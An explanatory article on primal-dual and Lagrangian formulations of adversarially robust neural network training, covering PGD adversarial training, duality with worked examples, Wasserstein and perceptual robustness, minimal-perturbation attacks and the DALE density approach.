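# Primal-dual training of robust neural networks: min-max formulations and Lagrangian constraints on perturbations

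## Robust training as a constrained min-max problem

Robust training aims to make a neural network perform well on inputs that an adversary has altered within stated limits. It is usually written as a min-max problem, in which training lowers the network's loss while a search for damaging alterations raises it. Primal-dual robust training adds constraints to this problem, such as a maximum loss on unaltered inputs, and enforces them with Lagrange multipliers, weights that the algorithm adjusts during training. Most experiments use small image datasets, mainly MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour pictures of ten kinds of object).

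### Perturbations and the robust loss

An adversarial perturbation δ is a change to an input x, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a network misclassify x + δ. Ordinary training gives very little protection against it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST to 99.2% accuracy. When they moved every pixel of the test images one step in the direction that raised the loss, accuracy fell to 6.4%.

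Any claim of robustness needs a statement of what the adversary may do. The perturbation set Δ supplies it. Usually Δ contains every δ whose norm is at most a radius ε:

$$\Delta = \{\delta : \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon\}$$

The most common norm is ℓ∞, which measures the largest change to any single coordinate. On CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255, so each colour value can change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm instead measures the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation.

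A norm ball is a convenient approximation of the set of inputs that look the same to a person, and it suits images better than other data. Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, give the example of credit scoring, where rules such as the debt-to-income ratio link the features. A ball around a loan application contains many vectors that no real application could produce, so they define the allowed changes by the rules the altered input must obey.

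Write f_θ for the network with weights θ, and ℓ for the loss on one example with label y. Ordinary training minimises the average clean loss, the loss on unaltered examples. Robust training minimises the average robust loss, which is the largest loss on an example over all perturbations in Δ:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

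The adversary picks a separate δ for each example after seeing θ, so a low value of this objective means that no perturbation in Δ increases the loss much on a typical example. It guarantees nothing about perturbations outside Δ.

Both the minimization and the maximization are hard because the loss is non-convex in θ and non-concave in δ. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017) proved in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, units that output max(0, z). In practice, training methods usually approximate the inner maximum.

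### One iteration of PGD adversarial training

Projected gradient ascent (PGD) became the standard approximation. Mądry and colleagues put it inside the training loop in 2017. With their CIFAR-10 settings, one iteration runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images and give each one a random starting δ inside Δ.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every coordinate of δ by 2 (on the 0–255 scale) in the direction of the gradient's sign.
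3. Project back onto Δ. For an ℓ∞ ball this just clips each coordinate to the range from −8 to 8.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until δ has taken seven steps.
5. Hold δ still, compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ with respect to the weights, and take one descent step on θ. Then throw δ away.

Steps 2 and 3 together are the update

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\big[\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\, \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\big]$$

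where Π_Δ is the projection and α the step size. Seven steps of size 2 could carry a pixel 14 units from where it started, so the projection does real work. The method is also expensive: every weight update takes eight gradient computations where ordinary training takes one.

The gradient in step 5 treats δ as a constant, although δ depends on θ. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is continuously differentiable, because the gradient at an exact inner maximiser then gives a descent direction for the maximum itself. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that networks with ReLUs break the smoothness condition and that seven steps of PGD do not find an exact maximiser, so they rely on experiments. The adversarial training loss fell steadily, and when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images from each dataset, the final loss values clustered tightly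 with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient methods would not find much worse perturbations, but isolated ones that these methods miss may still exist.

The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under the seven-step attack used in training and to 45.8% under a 20-step version.

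Robust accuracy has risen considerably since then. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranging from 43.21% to 70.69% at the same radius. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) still use the basic method as a benchmark and count adversarial training among the most effective defences. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust models with ordinary ones of matching architecture and finds that the robust models are still substantially less accurate on clean data.

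PGD training is the model case of fixed-attack adversarial training. The word "fixed" needs some care, because the perturbations themselves change at every iteration as the weights change. What stays put is the recipe:

- the radius ε;
- the number and size of the attack's steps;
- the loss that the attack maximises;
- the weights on the terms of the training loss.

These choices have large effects. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with a one-step attack at a large radius, the networks overfitted to that attack and had no robustness to PGD. Their own training method puts all the weight on the robust loss and none on the clean loss. TRADES, another common benchmark, adds a penalty to the clean loss for differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed inputs, weighted by a coefficient the user chooses. With either method, the user sets the weights before training and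 learns the resulting clean accuracy only afterwards.

### The Lagrangian and its dual, worked by hand

Suppose the user would rather state the clean loss they can accept and have training find the weights on the losses. This is a constrained problem: minimise f(θ) subject to g(θ) ≤ ρ, where ρ is the constraint level. A choice of θ that satisfies the constraint is feasible. The Lagrangian folds the constraint into the objective, using a multiplier ν ≥ 0:

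$$L(\theta,\nu) = f(\theta) + \nu\,\big(g(\theta)-\rho\big)$$

As a toy example, suppose a network has a single weight θ. Let f(θ) = θ² stand in for the robust loss and g(θ) = (θ − 2)² for the clean loss, which must not exceed ρ = 1. Minimizing the robust loss alone gives θ = 0, where the clean loss is 4. The constraint restricts θ to values from 1 to 3, so the solution is θ = 1, where f = 1.

If θ violates the constraint, the bracketed term in the Lagrangian L is positive, so increasing ν makes L arbitrarily large. If θ is feasible, the maximum of L over ν is f(θ). Minimising this maximum over θ is therefore equivalent to solving the original problem, called the primal problem. The dual problem reverses the order by first minimising L over θ for each ν, then choosing the ν that gives the highest minimum.

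In the example, setting the derivative of L with respect to θ to zero gives θ = 2ν/(1 + ν). Substituting this back gives the dual function

$$d(\nu) = \frac{4\nu}{1+\nu} - \nu$$

Its value is 0 at ν = 0, about 0.83 at ν = 0.5, exactly 1 at ν = 1, and 0 again at ν = 3. None of these values exceeds 1, the best value of the primal problem. By weak duality, every multiplier gives a lower bound on the best primal value in any constrained problem, convex or not. At a feasible θ the bracket is zero or negative, so L is at most f(θ), and minimising L over all θ cannot raise it.

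Here the best lower bound, at ν = 1, equals the primal value, which is called strong duality. It holds because f and g are convex and some θ, such as θ = 2, satisfies the constraint strictly (Slater's condition). The optimal multiplier tells us approximately how much the best f falls per unit of increase in ρ, for small increases. Relaxing ρ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the best f by about 0.1, which is ν times the relaxation.

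Without convexity, the optimal primal and dual values can differ, and the difference is called the duality gap. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x being at most some level. When that level is 0.6, the optimum is 0.8. But the Lagrangian is concave in x, so its minimum is always at one end of the interval, and the best lower bound that any multiplier gives is only 0.4. Neural networks are non-convex, so strong duality is not guaranteed. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, bound the gap under assumptions about how expressive the network is.

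### Gradient descent-ascent

Nobody can minimise the Lagrangian of a large network exactly for each value of ν. The practical method is gradient descent-ascent, which takes small steps on both variables:

$$\nu \leftarrow \big[\nu + \eta_d\,(g(\theta)-\rho)\big]_+ , \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_p \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\nu)$$

The bracket with the plus sign replaces negative values with zero, and η_d and η_p are step sizes. The dual update raises ν while the constraint is violated and lowers it when there is slack. The primal update is an ordinary training step on a weighted sum of losses. In the one-weight example, ν and θ both start at 0, and both step sizes are 0.25. After one round, ν and θ are both 0.75. After two, they are about 0.89 and 0.93, and after three, about 0.93 and 0.96. Both approach their solution value of 1.

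Setting η_d to zero freezes the multiplier and turns the method into training with a fixed penalty, as Ramirez and colleagues point out. The derivative of L with respect to ν is the constraint violation, which training has usually computed already, so Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, call the overhead of updating the multiplier negligible. They describe the method as a dominant approach in constrained deep learning, and *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) treats it as the standard primal-dual scheme.

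The two updates can happen simultaneously, both using the old values, or alternately, with the second using the result of the first. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024) proved in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* that alternating is faster when the function is strongly convex in the minimising variable and strongly concave in the maximising one.

Plain descent-ascent is not guaranteed to converge, even for convex-concave problems. The simplest counterexample is the function xy, with x minimising and y maximising. Simultaneous steps of size η multiply the distance from the solution by √(1 + η²), so the variables spiral outwards. Alternating steps keep the variables bounded, but they circle the solution without converging. The same kind of coupling appears in a Lagrangian, which is always linear in its multiplier ν and contains the product of ν and the constraint.

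### Three players

Robust training with a constraint on clean loss has three variables in motion. Robey and colleagues write the whole problem, for N training examples, as

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0}\;\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_n+\delta),y_n\big) + \nu\big(\ell(f_\theta(x_n),y_n)-\rho\big)\Big]$$

The weights θ minimise the Lagrangian and the multiplier ν maximises it, while each perturbation δ maximises the loss on its own example. Because the maximisation over ν is outermost, this is the dual problem, and by weak duality its value can be lower than the constrained optimum but never higher.

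Both δ and ν are updated by ascent, and authors use "min-max", "saddle point" and "descent-ascent" for either one paired with θ, which makes the literature confusing. Each example has its own δ, which is confined to Δ and which PGD training discards after each weight update. The whole dataset shares a single ν, which has no upper limit and carries over between updates, so it accumulates past violations. In DALE (Dual Adversarial Learning), the algorithm that Robey and colleagues built on this problem, δ takes several steps for each batch, θ takes one, and ν is updated only after a full pass through the data.

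A poor search for the perturbation δ makes the network look more robust than it is. A badly adjusted multiplier ν leaves the clean loss above ρ or pushes it needlessly far below, which reduces robustness. The loss is non-concave in δ, while the Lagrangian is linear in ν, so a convergence result for one seldom applies to the other. The 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues has δ and θ but no ν, so it is min-max training but not primal-dual in the sense of having a multiplier on performance.

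### Different constraints behind one name

Researchers have applied Lagrangian methods to robust training in at least three places, and "primal-dual robust training" can mean any of them.

One constraint limits the size of the perturbation δ. PGD enforces it by projection, which needs no multiplier. Sinha and colleagues replace the hard limit with a penalty, so the adversary maximises the loss minus γ times the size of the perturbation, with γ set in advance.

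Another constraint is that each layer's output must equal the next layer's input. *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) imposes this constraint on the adversary's search and attaches multipliers to the layer equations. Any values of the multipliers give a valid upper bound on the damage a perturbation can do.

The constraint on performance, with ν as its multiplier, is the version in the three-player formula above.

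| Constraint on | The multiplier weighs | Role of the multiplier | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perturbation | The size of the change to the input | Fixed price; the exact dual would minimise over it | Sinha and colleagues |
| The layer equations | The mismatch between one layer's output and the next layer's input | Minimises an upper bound, together with θ | Dvijotham and colleagues |
| The network's performance | The excess of clean loss over ρ | Maximises the Lagrangian, against θ | Robey and colleagues |

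Each multiplier is optimised in the opposite direction to the variables its constraint restricts. A limit on clean loss restricts the weights, which minimise the Lagrangian, so its multiplier ν maximises it. The layer equations restrict the adversary's search, which maximises the Lagrangian, so their multipliers minimise it, as the weights do. The same rule applies to the attack of Nishad and colleagues, which minimises the norm of δ subject to the domain's rules and to causing a misclassification. The multipliers on those constraints therefore maximise the Lagrangian, while the network's weights stay fixed.

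## Putting a price on the size of a perturbation

PGD keeps δ inside Δ by projection. The Lagrangian alternative lets δ go anywhere and charges for the distance. If c(δ) is the cost of a perturbation and ρ is the most it may cost, the adversary's problem becomes

$$\min_{\gamma \ge 0}\;\max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) - \gamma\,\big(c(\delta)-\rho\big)$$

Some methods adjust the multiplier γ by dual steps until the size of the perturbation equals the budget ρ. Others fix γ in advance, which makes the term γρ a constant, so ρ doesn't affect the search for δ.

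### A linear example

Suppose the loss is linear around x with gradient g = (3, 4), so a perturbation δ raises it by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂. If we measure the size of δ by half its squared Euclidean length, a radius of 0.5 gives ρ = ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

Projection solves this in one step. The best direction is that of g, which has length 5. Scaling g down to length 0.5 gives δ = (0.3, 0.4), and the loss rises by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5.

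With a penalty on the perturbation's size, the adversary maximises g·δ − (γ/2)‖δ‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives δ = g/γ, which has length 5/γ. At γ = 10 the length is 0.5, so the perturbation and the loss increase are the same as with projection.

Dual steps can find this price without knowing it in advance. The size constraint restricts a player who maximises, so γ moves to minimise the Lagrangian:

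$$\gamma \leftarrow \big[\gamma + \eta\,(\tfrac12\|\delta\|^2 - 0.125)\big]_+$$

The multiplier γ starts at 5, and the step size is η = 10. The adversary picks δ = (0.6, 0.8), so ½‖δ‖² = 0.5. This exceeds the limit by 0.375, so γ rises by 10 × 0.375 = 3.75.

| Dual steps taken | γ | δ | Length of δ | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | (0.60, 0.80) | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 8.75 | (0.34, 0.46) | 0.57 | 2.86 |
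| 2 | 9.13 | (0.33, 0.44) | 0.55 | 2.74 |
| 3 | 9.38 | (0.32, 0.43) | 0.53 | 2.66 |
| 10 | 9.93 | (0.30, 0.40) | 0.50 | 2.52 |

Every δ in the table is slightly longer than allowed, even the last one, if it isn't rounded. PGD keeps δ inside Δ after every step, but a search that penalizes the size of δ can stop outside Δ, so some attacks finish by projecting δ onto Δ.

Even a poorly chosen γ gives an upper bound on the true worst case. In this example, the maximised Lagrangian is 12.5/γ + 0.125γ, which is 3.125 at γ = 5 and reaches its minimum of 2.5, the true worst case, at γ = 10.

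A fixed penalty weight γ does not fix the size of the perturbation, though. If the gradient doubles to (6, 8), projection still returns (0.3, 0.4), while the penalty with γ = 10 now returns (0.6, 0.8). The form of the penalty matters too. If it were proportional to length instead of squared length, the best perturbation for the original gradient (3, 4) would be zero for γ above 5 and would grow without bound for γ below 5.

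Projection onto a Euclidean ball is exact and takes almost no computation, so finding the Lagrange multiplier by dual steps is wasted effort. Multipliers are useful when projection is hard, or when the penalty makes the search for δ easier.

### Wasserstein robust training

Sinha and colleagues use the charge to make the search easier. Their adversary moves the whole data distribution P₀ to a new distribution P. The Wasserstein distance W_c(P, P₀) is the lowest average cost of moving the points of P₀ so that they form P, and the adversary may choose any P within distance ρ:

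$$\min_\theta \;\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

Optimising over distributions looks hopeless, but duality reduces it to a familiar problem. Subtract γ(W_c(P, P₀) − ρ) from the average loss. Choosing P and the cheapest way to reach it amounts to choosing a destination for each original example. The shared budget was the only thing connecting the examples, and with a price in its place each one can be solved separately:

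$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;x,y) = \max_\delta\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y) - \gamma\,c(\delta)\big]$$

The worst-case loss is then

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell] \;=\; \min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho + \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\varphi_\gamma]\Big\}$$

This is an equality, with no duality gap, as long as the loss and the cost are continuous. The loss need not be concave in δ, because the adversary may split one example's probability among several destinations, and the average loss and average cost are both linear in how that probability is split.

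Sinha and colleagues fix γ instead of prescribing ρ. Training then works as in PGD, except that the ascent maximises the loss minus the penalty and needs no projection. After training, the average transport cost of the perturbations shows how much robustness the chosen γ produced.

A large enough penalty weight γ makes the maximization over δ easy. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. The loss then curves upwards by at most L in any direction. Subtracting the penalty γ·½‖δ‖² lowers the curvature by γ in every direction, so if γ is greater than L, the penalized loss is strongly concave in δ. It then has a single maximum, and gradient ascent shrinks the distance to it by a constant factor per step.

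The single peak also removes the difficulty with Danskin's theorem, because the gradient at the peak is the true gradient of φ_γ. Sinha and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent then approaches a stationary point at a rate of 1/√T after T steps, the same as in ordinary non-convex training. An inexact ascent adds an error proportional to its inaccuracy divided by γ − L. ReLUs have kinks, so no finite L exists for them. The experiments with guarantees therefore use ELUs, a smooth alternative.

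The certificate applies the upper bound from the linear example to a dataset. For any γ and ρ, the worst-case loss is at most γρ plus the average of φ_γ. The bound is tight when ρ equals the average cost of the perturbations that the ascent found. Extending it from the training set to the underlying population adds a statistical error term that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The paper acknowledges that for deep networks this term can be too large for the bound to be useful in practice, and its plots omit the term. A bound for a particular test set does not need it.

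### An average budget is a different threat

The Wasserstein adversary has a budget for the average cost across examples, whereas PGD training gives each example its own budget. Suppose two examples have linear losses with gradients of lengths 1 and 7, and the cost and the budget of 0.125 are the same as before. With a budget for each example, both move by 0.5, and their losses rise by 0.5 and 3.5, or 2.0 on average. With an average budget, the right price is again 10, so the examples move by 0.1 and 0.7, and their losses rise by 0.1 and 4.9, or 2.5 on average.

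The average-budget adversary is stronger because it can always perturb every example by the same amount, and it gains by shifting budget to examples with steep losses. A Wasserstein certificate at level ρ therefore also covers an adversary with a budget of ρ per example, with some slack (2.5 against 2.0 here). The certificate bounds the average loss over the dataset, so it can be low even if the network is easy to fool on a few images. During training, the adversary barely perturbs examples with flat losses.

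### Why the guarantee fades at larger radii

At the peak, the gradient of the loss equals γδ, so the perturbation's length is the gradient's length divided by γ. Larger perturbations require a smaller γ, and once γ falls below L there may be several peaks. Gradient ascent may then stop at one that isn't the highest, giving too small a value for φ_γ. The formula for the certificate still holds, but the computed value may be too low to give a valid bound.

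Sinha and colleagues trained a small convolutional network with ELUs on MNIST, using 15 ascent steps and a γ of 0.04 times the average length of an image vector. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images, and clean accuracy was at least 99%. When they halved γ, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between their method and other adversarial training became less apparent. They acknowledge that at large budgets their method is a heuristic, like other adversarial training methods. Against large ℓ∞ attacks, it did worse than methods trained for that norm.

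Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is about as long as adversarial training usually takes. The guarantee holds and adds no extra time, which I think matters, but it covers perturbations much smaller than those in most robustness benchmarks.

### When projection is hard: perceptual distance

Some distances have no convenient projection. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) measures perturbations with LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two images produce in a neural network. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than ℓ2 distance does. The images within LPIPS distance ε of an original form a non-convex set, and projecting onto it requires its own iterative search.

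Their Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA) uses a price instead. With d for the LPIPS distance, it maximises

$$\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big) - \gamma\,\max\big(0,\; d(x,x+\delta)-\varepsilon\big)$$

Unlike the penalty in Wasserstein training, this penalty is zero inside the radius. The attack starts with a penalty weight of γ = 0.01 and runs gradient ascent. If the resulting perturbation lies outside the radius, the attack multiplies γ by ten and repeats, for five rounds in all. If the perturbation is still too large, a final projection brings it back to the radius. This is a coarse dual update that can only increase γ.

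Five rounds for every weight update would be too slow, so training uses a faster version, Fast-LPA. It runs a single round of ten steps, raising γ from 1 to 10, and skips the projection. The schedule is the same for every image, whether or not the perturbation is too large, so γ is a preset penalty and does not adapt as a multiplier would. If LPIPS uses activations from the network being trained, the attack needs one more backward pass than PGD with the same number of steps, and about twice as many forward passes.

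Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is ordinary adversarial training with Fast-LPA as the attack. Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them against ℓ∞, ℓ2, spatial distortion and recolouring attacks. The column "all four" gives the percentage of images the network classified correctly under all four attacks.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ∞ at 8/255 | All four | LPA |
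|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0 | 25.7 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| PAT, network's own activations | 82.4 | 30.2 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet activations | 71.6 | 28.7 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

PAT roughly matches or beats training on all four attacks, although it trains on none of them and takes a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with a JPEG-based attack added, PAT reached 32.5%, against 12.3% for ℓ2 training and 0.5% for ℓ∞ training. However, PAT is less accurate against the ℓ∞ attack than ℓ∞ training is, and the last column shows that the full Lagrangian attack still defeats PAT networks on more than 90% of images.

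The penalty probably accounts for only part of PAT's robustness. It mainly reduces computation enough to make training on a perceptual perturbation set practical, but it also lets perturbations exceed the bound, as in the linear example. When the researchers added a projection to the training attack, accuracy under all four attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Training without projection at a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.5 gave a similar 4.9%. Their explanation is that skipping the projection enlarges the effective radius, so some of PAT's robustness comes from training on larger perturbations than the stated ε allows.

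### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Another family of attacks instead looks for the smallest δ that causes a misclassification. The multiplier then weights the misclassification constraint, so it acts like the inverse of γ. The Carlini–Wagner attack finds this weight by solving the whole problem again for each candidate value. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that the best value ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST images, a factor of about 65,000, so a single weight would not suit all of them.

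*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) presents ALMA, an attack that updates δ and the multiplier together at every step. Textbook augmented Lagrangian methods, which add a penalty on violations to the Lagrangian, solve the inner problem almost completely before updating the multiplier. Updating the multiplier at every step made it spike, so the researchers smoothed it with a moving average. In one MNIST example, smoothing reduced the length of the final perturbation from 2.13 to 1.71.

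ALMA is much more efficient than trial and error. On CIFAR-10, ALMA with 1,000 steps found ℓ2 perturbations with a median length of 0.38, while Carlini–Wagner needed about 8,000 backward passes to reach 0.40. For LPIPS, ALMA's median was 0.006, against 0.054 for LPA combined with a binary search over the radius, at a similar number of passes. The comparison is somewhat unfair because LPA was built for a fixed radius, but a ninefold difference suggests that changing the penalty weight by factors of ten, as LPA does, is inefficient.

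*PDPGD* (Matyasko and Chau, 2021) describes the search for a small adversarial perturbation as a two-player game. The first player changes the perturbation to reduce its norm plus a weighted, smooth surrogate for the misclassification constraint. The second raises the weight while the network still classifies the image correctly and lowers it once the attack succeeds. The second player can use the actual constraint, which has no useful gradient, because updating the weight only requires knowing whether the constraint holds. For non-smooth norms such as ℓ∞, the attack replaces the gradient step on the norm with a proximal step, which minimises the norm plus a penalty for moving far from the current point.

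Each step takes about as much computation as a PGD step. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, 100 restarts of the attack reduced the tested networks' average accuracy over five radii to 30.8%, compared with 31.7% for 100 restarts of PGD, in nearly the same running time. Ten restarts reduced it to 31.2% in about a ninth of the time. Much of this efficiency comes from covering all five radii in one search, whereas PGD must run again for each radius. Training normally uses a single radius, so it would not benefit from this.

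### Whether training can afford these searches

Rony and colleagues, like Matyasko and Chau, used their attack only to test networks that were already trained, because training with it would take too much computation. A 100-step search takes 101 gradient computations per weight update, nearly thirteen times as many as seven-step PGD. At 500 or 1,000 steps, such training is impractical for most purposes. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) reports that ALMA typically takes hundreds to thousands of backward passes.

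The DDN attack, from the 2018 work on decoupling direction and norm, comes closest to a test. It also looks for a minimal perturbation, but instead of using a multiplier, it projects δ onto a sphere whose radius shrinks by 5% when the attack succeeds and grows by 5% when it fails. Its designers did use it in training, with 100 steps per weight update. To save time on CIFAR-10, they first trained on clean images for 200 epochs (passes through the data), then used the attack for a final 30.

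The resulting network kept 67.6% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, while the network of Mądry and colleagues kept 56.1%. That network was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, so the comparison is weak evidence for the value of minimal perturbations. *MMA Training* (2018), which also trains on minimal perturbations to push the decision boundary away from the data, reports ℓ2 results similar to those of DDN training. Minimal-norm searches can therefore work inside training, given enough compute, but the evidence comes from versions without a Lagrange multiplier.

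### Duality for adversarial objectives in 2026

Strategic classification is one area where training includes a multiplier-based search. The adversaries here are people who alter their own data to get a favourable decision, for instance from a university's admissions model. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, model each person as seeking the lowest-cost change that produces a positive decision. A second constraint caps the cost at 2, the person's gain from moving the classifier's output from −1 to +1. Projected gradient steps update the altered data and two multipliers together. If the result violates a constraint, the method leaves the person's data unchanged.

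Their training method also differentiates through the response. An applicant minimises their own cost without regard to the classifier's loss, so Danskin's theorem does not help here, and the effect of θ on the response adds a term to the gradient. Geary and colleagues compute this term from the optimality conditions of the constrained problem, and they report better accuracy on manipulated data across several common datasets. For a linear classifier with squared Euclidean cost, their search reproduces the known exact response.

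In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, Bungert and Schmitt (2026) keep a hard limit ε on the size of a perturbation instead of penalizing its size. They build on an earlier result that, for two-class problems where the classifier can be any function, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training plus ε times a penalty on the decision boundary, which is roughly the boundary's length where it passes near data. They prove a dual formula for this penalty as a maximum over "random walks", which assign to each data point a probability distribution restricted to points within distance ε.

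This formula could support primal-dual algorithms like those that already work well for removing noise from images, though the paper is theoretical and tests none. The problem is convex in the classifier's outputs but not in a network's weights, so a convergence guarantee would not carry over directly to deep learning. Bungert and Schmitt also object to the way most researchers use Danskin's theorem. They argue that taking the gradient at one worst perturbation is justified only if that perturbation is unique, which they consider too strong an assumption for most real problems. A large penalty on perturbation size ensures uniqueness for small perturbations, while their random walks can spread the weight over several worst perturbations.

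## Replacing the worst perturbation with a distribution

In 2021, Robey and colleagues had already trained neural networks by spreading weight over several perturbations. In theory, their algorithm DALE draws δ at random from a distribution that favours high losses, rather than looking for the single worst δ. They derive this distribution from Lagrangian duality, with a separate constraint, and so a separate multiplier, for every perturbation in Δ.

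### One constraint for every perturbation

Hold the weights and one example fixed, and write ℓ(δ) for the loss at x + δ. The robust loss is the smallest number t that the loss never exceeds:

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(\delta)\;=\;\min_{t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell(\delta)\le t\ \text{ for every }\delta\in\Delta$$

This is a semi-infinite problem: it has finitely many variables (here only t) and infinitely many constraints. Each constraint gets a multiplier λ(δ) ≥ 0, and the sum over constraints in the Lagrangian becomes an integral:

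$$L(t,\lambda)=t+\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\big(\ell(\delta)-t\big)\,d\delta \;=\; t\Big(1-\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,d\delta\Big)+\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,\ell(\delta)\,d\delta$$

Nothing restricts t, so minimising over it sends L to minus infinity unless the multipliers integrate to exactly 1. If they do, t drops out and the dual problem is

$$\sup_{\lambda\ge0,\;\int\lambda=1}\;\int_\Delta\lambda(\delta)\,\ell(\delta)\,d\delta$$

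A non-negative function that integrates to 1 is a probability density. The adversary now chooses a density over Δ and receives the expected loss. Robey and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 that training against the adversary's best densities, one for each example in the dataset, has the same optimal value as training against the worst perturbations.

The new problem is linear in λ however irregular the loss is in δ, so it has no poor local maxima. But the unknown is now a function on a space with thousands of dimensions. Any density gives a lower bound on the robust loss. With uniform noise, for instance, the method becomes ordinary data augmentation.

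### The shape of the density

Left alone, the maximisation pushes the density towards the peak of the loss. To get a usable formula, Robey and colleagues cap the integral of λ². This integral is large when the density is concentrated in a small region, so the cap forces it to spread out. Let κ be the multiplier on the cap and μ the multiplier on the requirement that the density integrate to 1. The best value of λ at each δ then maximises λℓ(δ) − κλ² − μλ, and setting the derivative to zero gives Proposition 3.2:

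$$\lambda^\star(\delta)=\frac{[\ell(\delta)-\mu]_+}{Z}$$

Here Z is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. The density is zero wherever the loss is below the threshold μ, and above the threshold it grows in proportion to the difference between the loss and μ. A looser cap gives a higher threshold. At μ = 0 the density is proportional to the loss, and as μ approaches the maximum loss the density concentrates on the worst perturbation.

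### Is there a best density?

A one-dimensional case shows how this works. Let δ range over [−1, 1] and let the loss be 1 + δ, so the true maximum is 2, at δ = 1. For a threshold μ between 0 and 2, the density is zero up to δ = μ − 1 and then rises in a straight line. The expected loss lies two-thirds of the way from μ to 2:

$$\mu+\tfrac23(2-\mu)=\frac{4+\mu}{3}$$

A threshold of 0 gives a value of 4/3, a threshold of 1 gives 5/3, and a threshold of 1.9 gives about 1.97, compared with 1 for uniform noise. The value approaches 2 as the threshold does. At these thresholds it falls short of 2 by 4/(9c), where c is the cap on the integral of λ², so it stays below 2 for every finite cap.

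No density gives an expected loss of 2, because every density assigns probability zero to the single point δ = 1, and the loss is below 2 everywhere else. In general, the expected loss under a density reaches the maximum loss only if the loss equals its maximum throughout a region of positive volume. A loss that counts errors often has such a region, but the smooth losses used in training usually don't.

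Robey and colleagues also write the dual as a maximum, observe that the allowed densities exclude point masses, and conclude that the optimal distribution is non-atomic, meaning that no single perturbation has positive probability. They infer that solving the robust problem does not require finding worst-case perturbations. The two values are indeed equal, but in the example no density attains the maximum, and densities approach it only by concentrating on perturbations ever closer to the worst one. Their proof starts with an optimal density and uses its finite square integral as the cap, so it assumes that such a density exists.

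*Solving Differential Equations with Constrained Learning* (Moro and Chamon, 2024), later work by one of the same researchers, corrects the statement. It proves that for any tolerance there is a threshold below the maximum whose density gives an expected loss within that tolerance of the worst-case loss, as happens in the example. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), still has the original version.

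Allowing point masses can also ensure that the maximum is attained. In *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let the adversary use any probability distribution over the allowed perturbations. They prove that the maximum is then attained, and only by distributions that put all their probability on worst-case perturbations.

### When randomness helps the adversary

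Randomness therefore gives the adversary no extra power in robust training, where the adversary sees θ before choosing δ. Meunier and colleagues note that for any classifier, even a randomised one, some deterministic attack is a best response. Randomness matters when the adversary must commit to a strategy before seeing θ.

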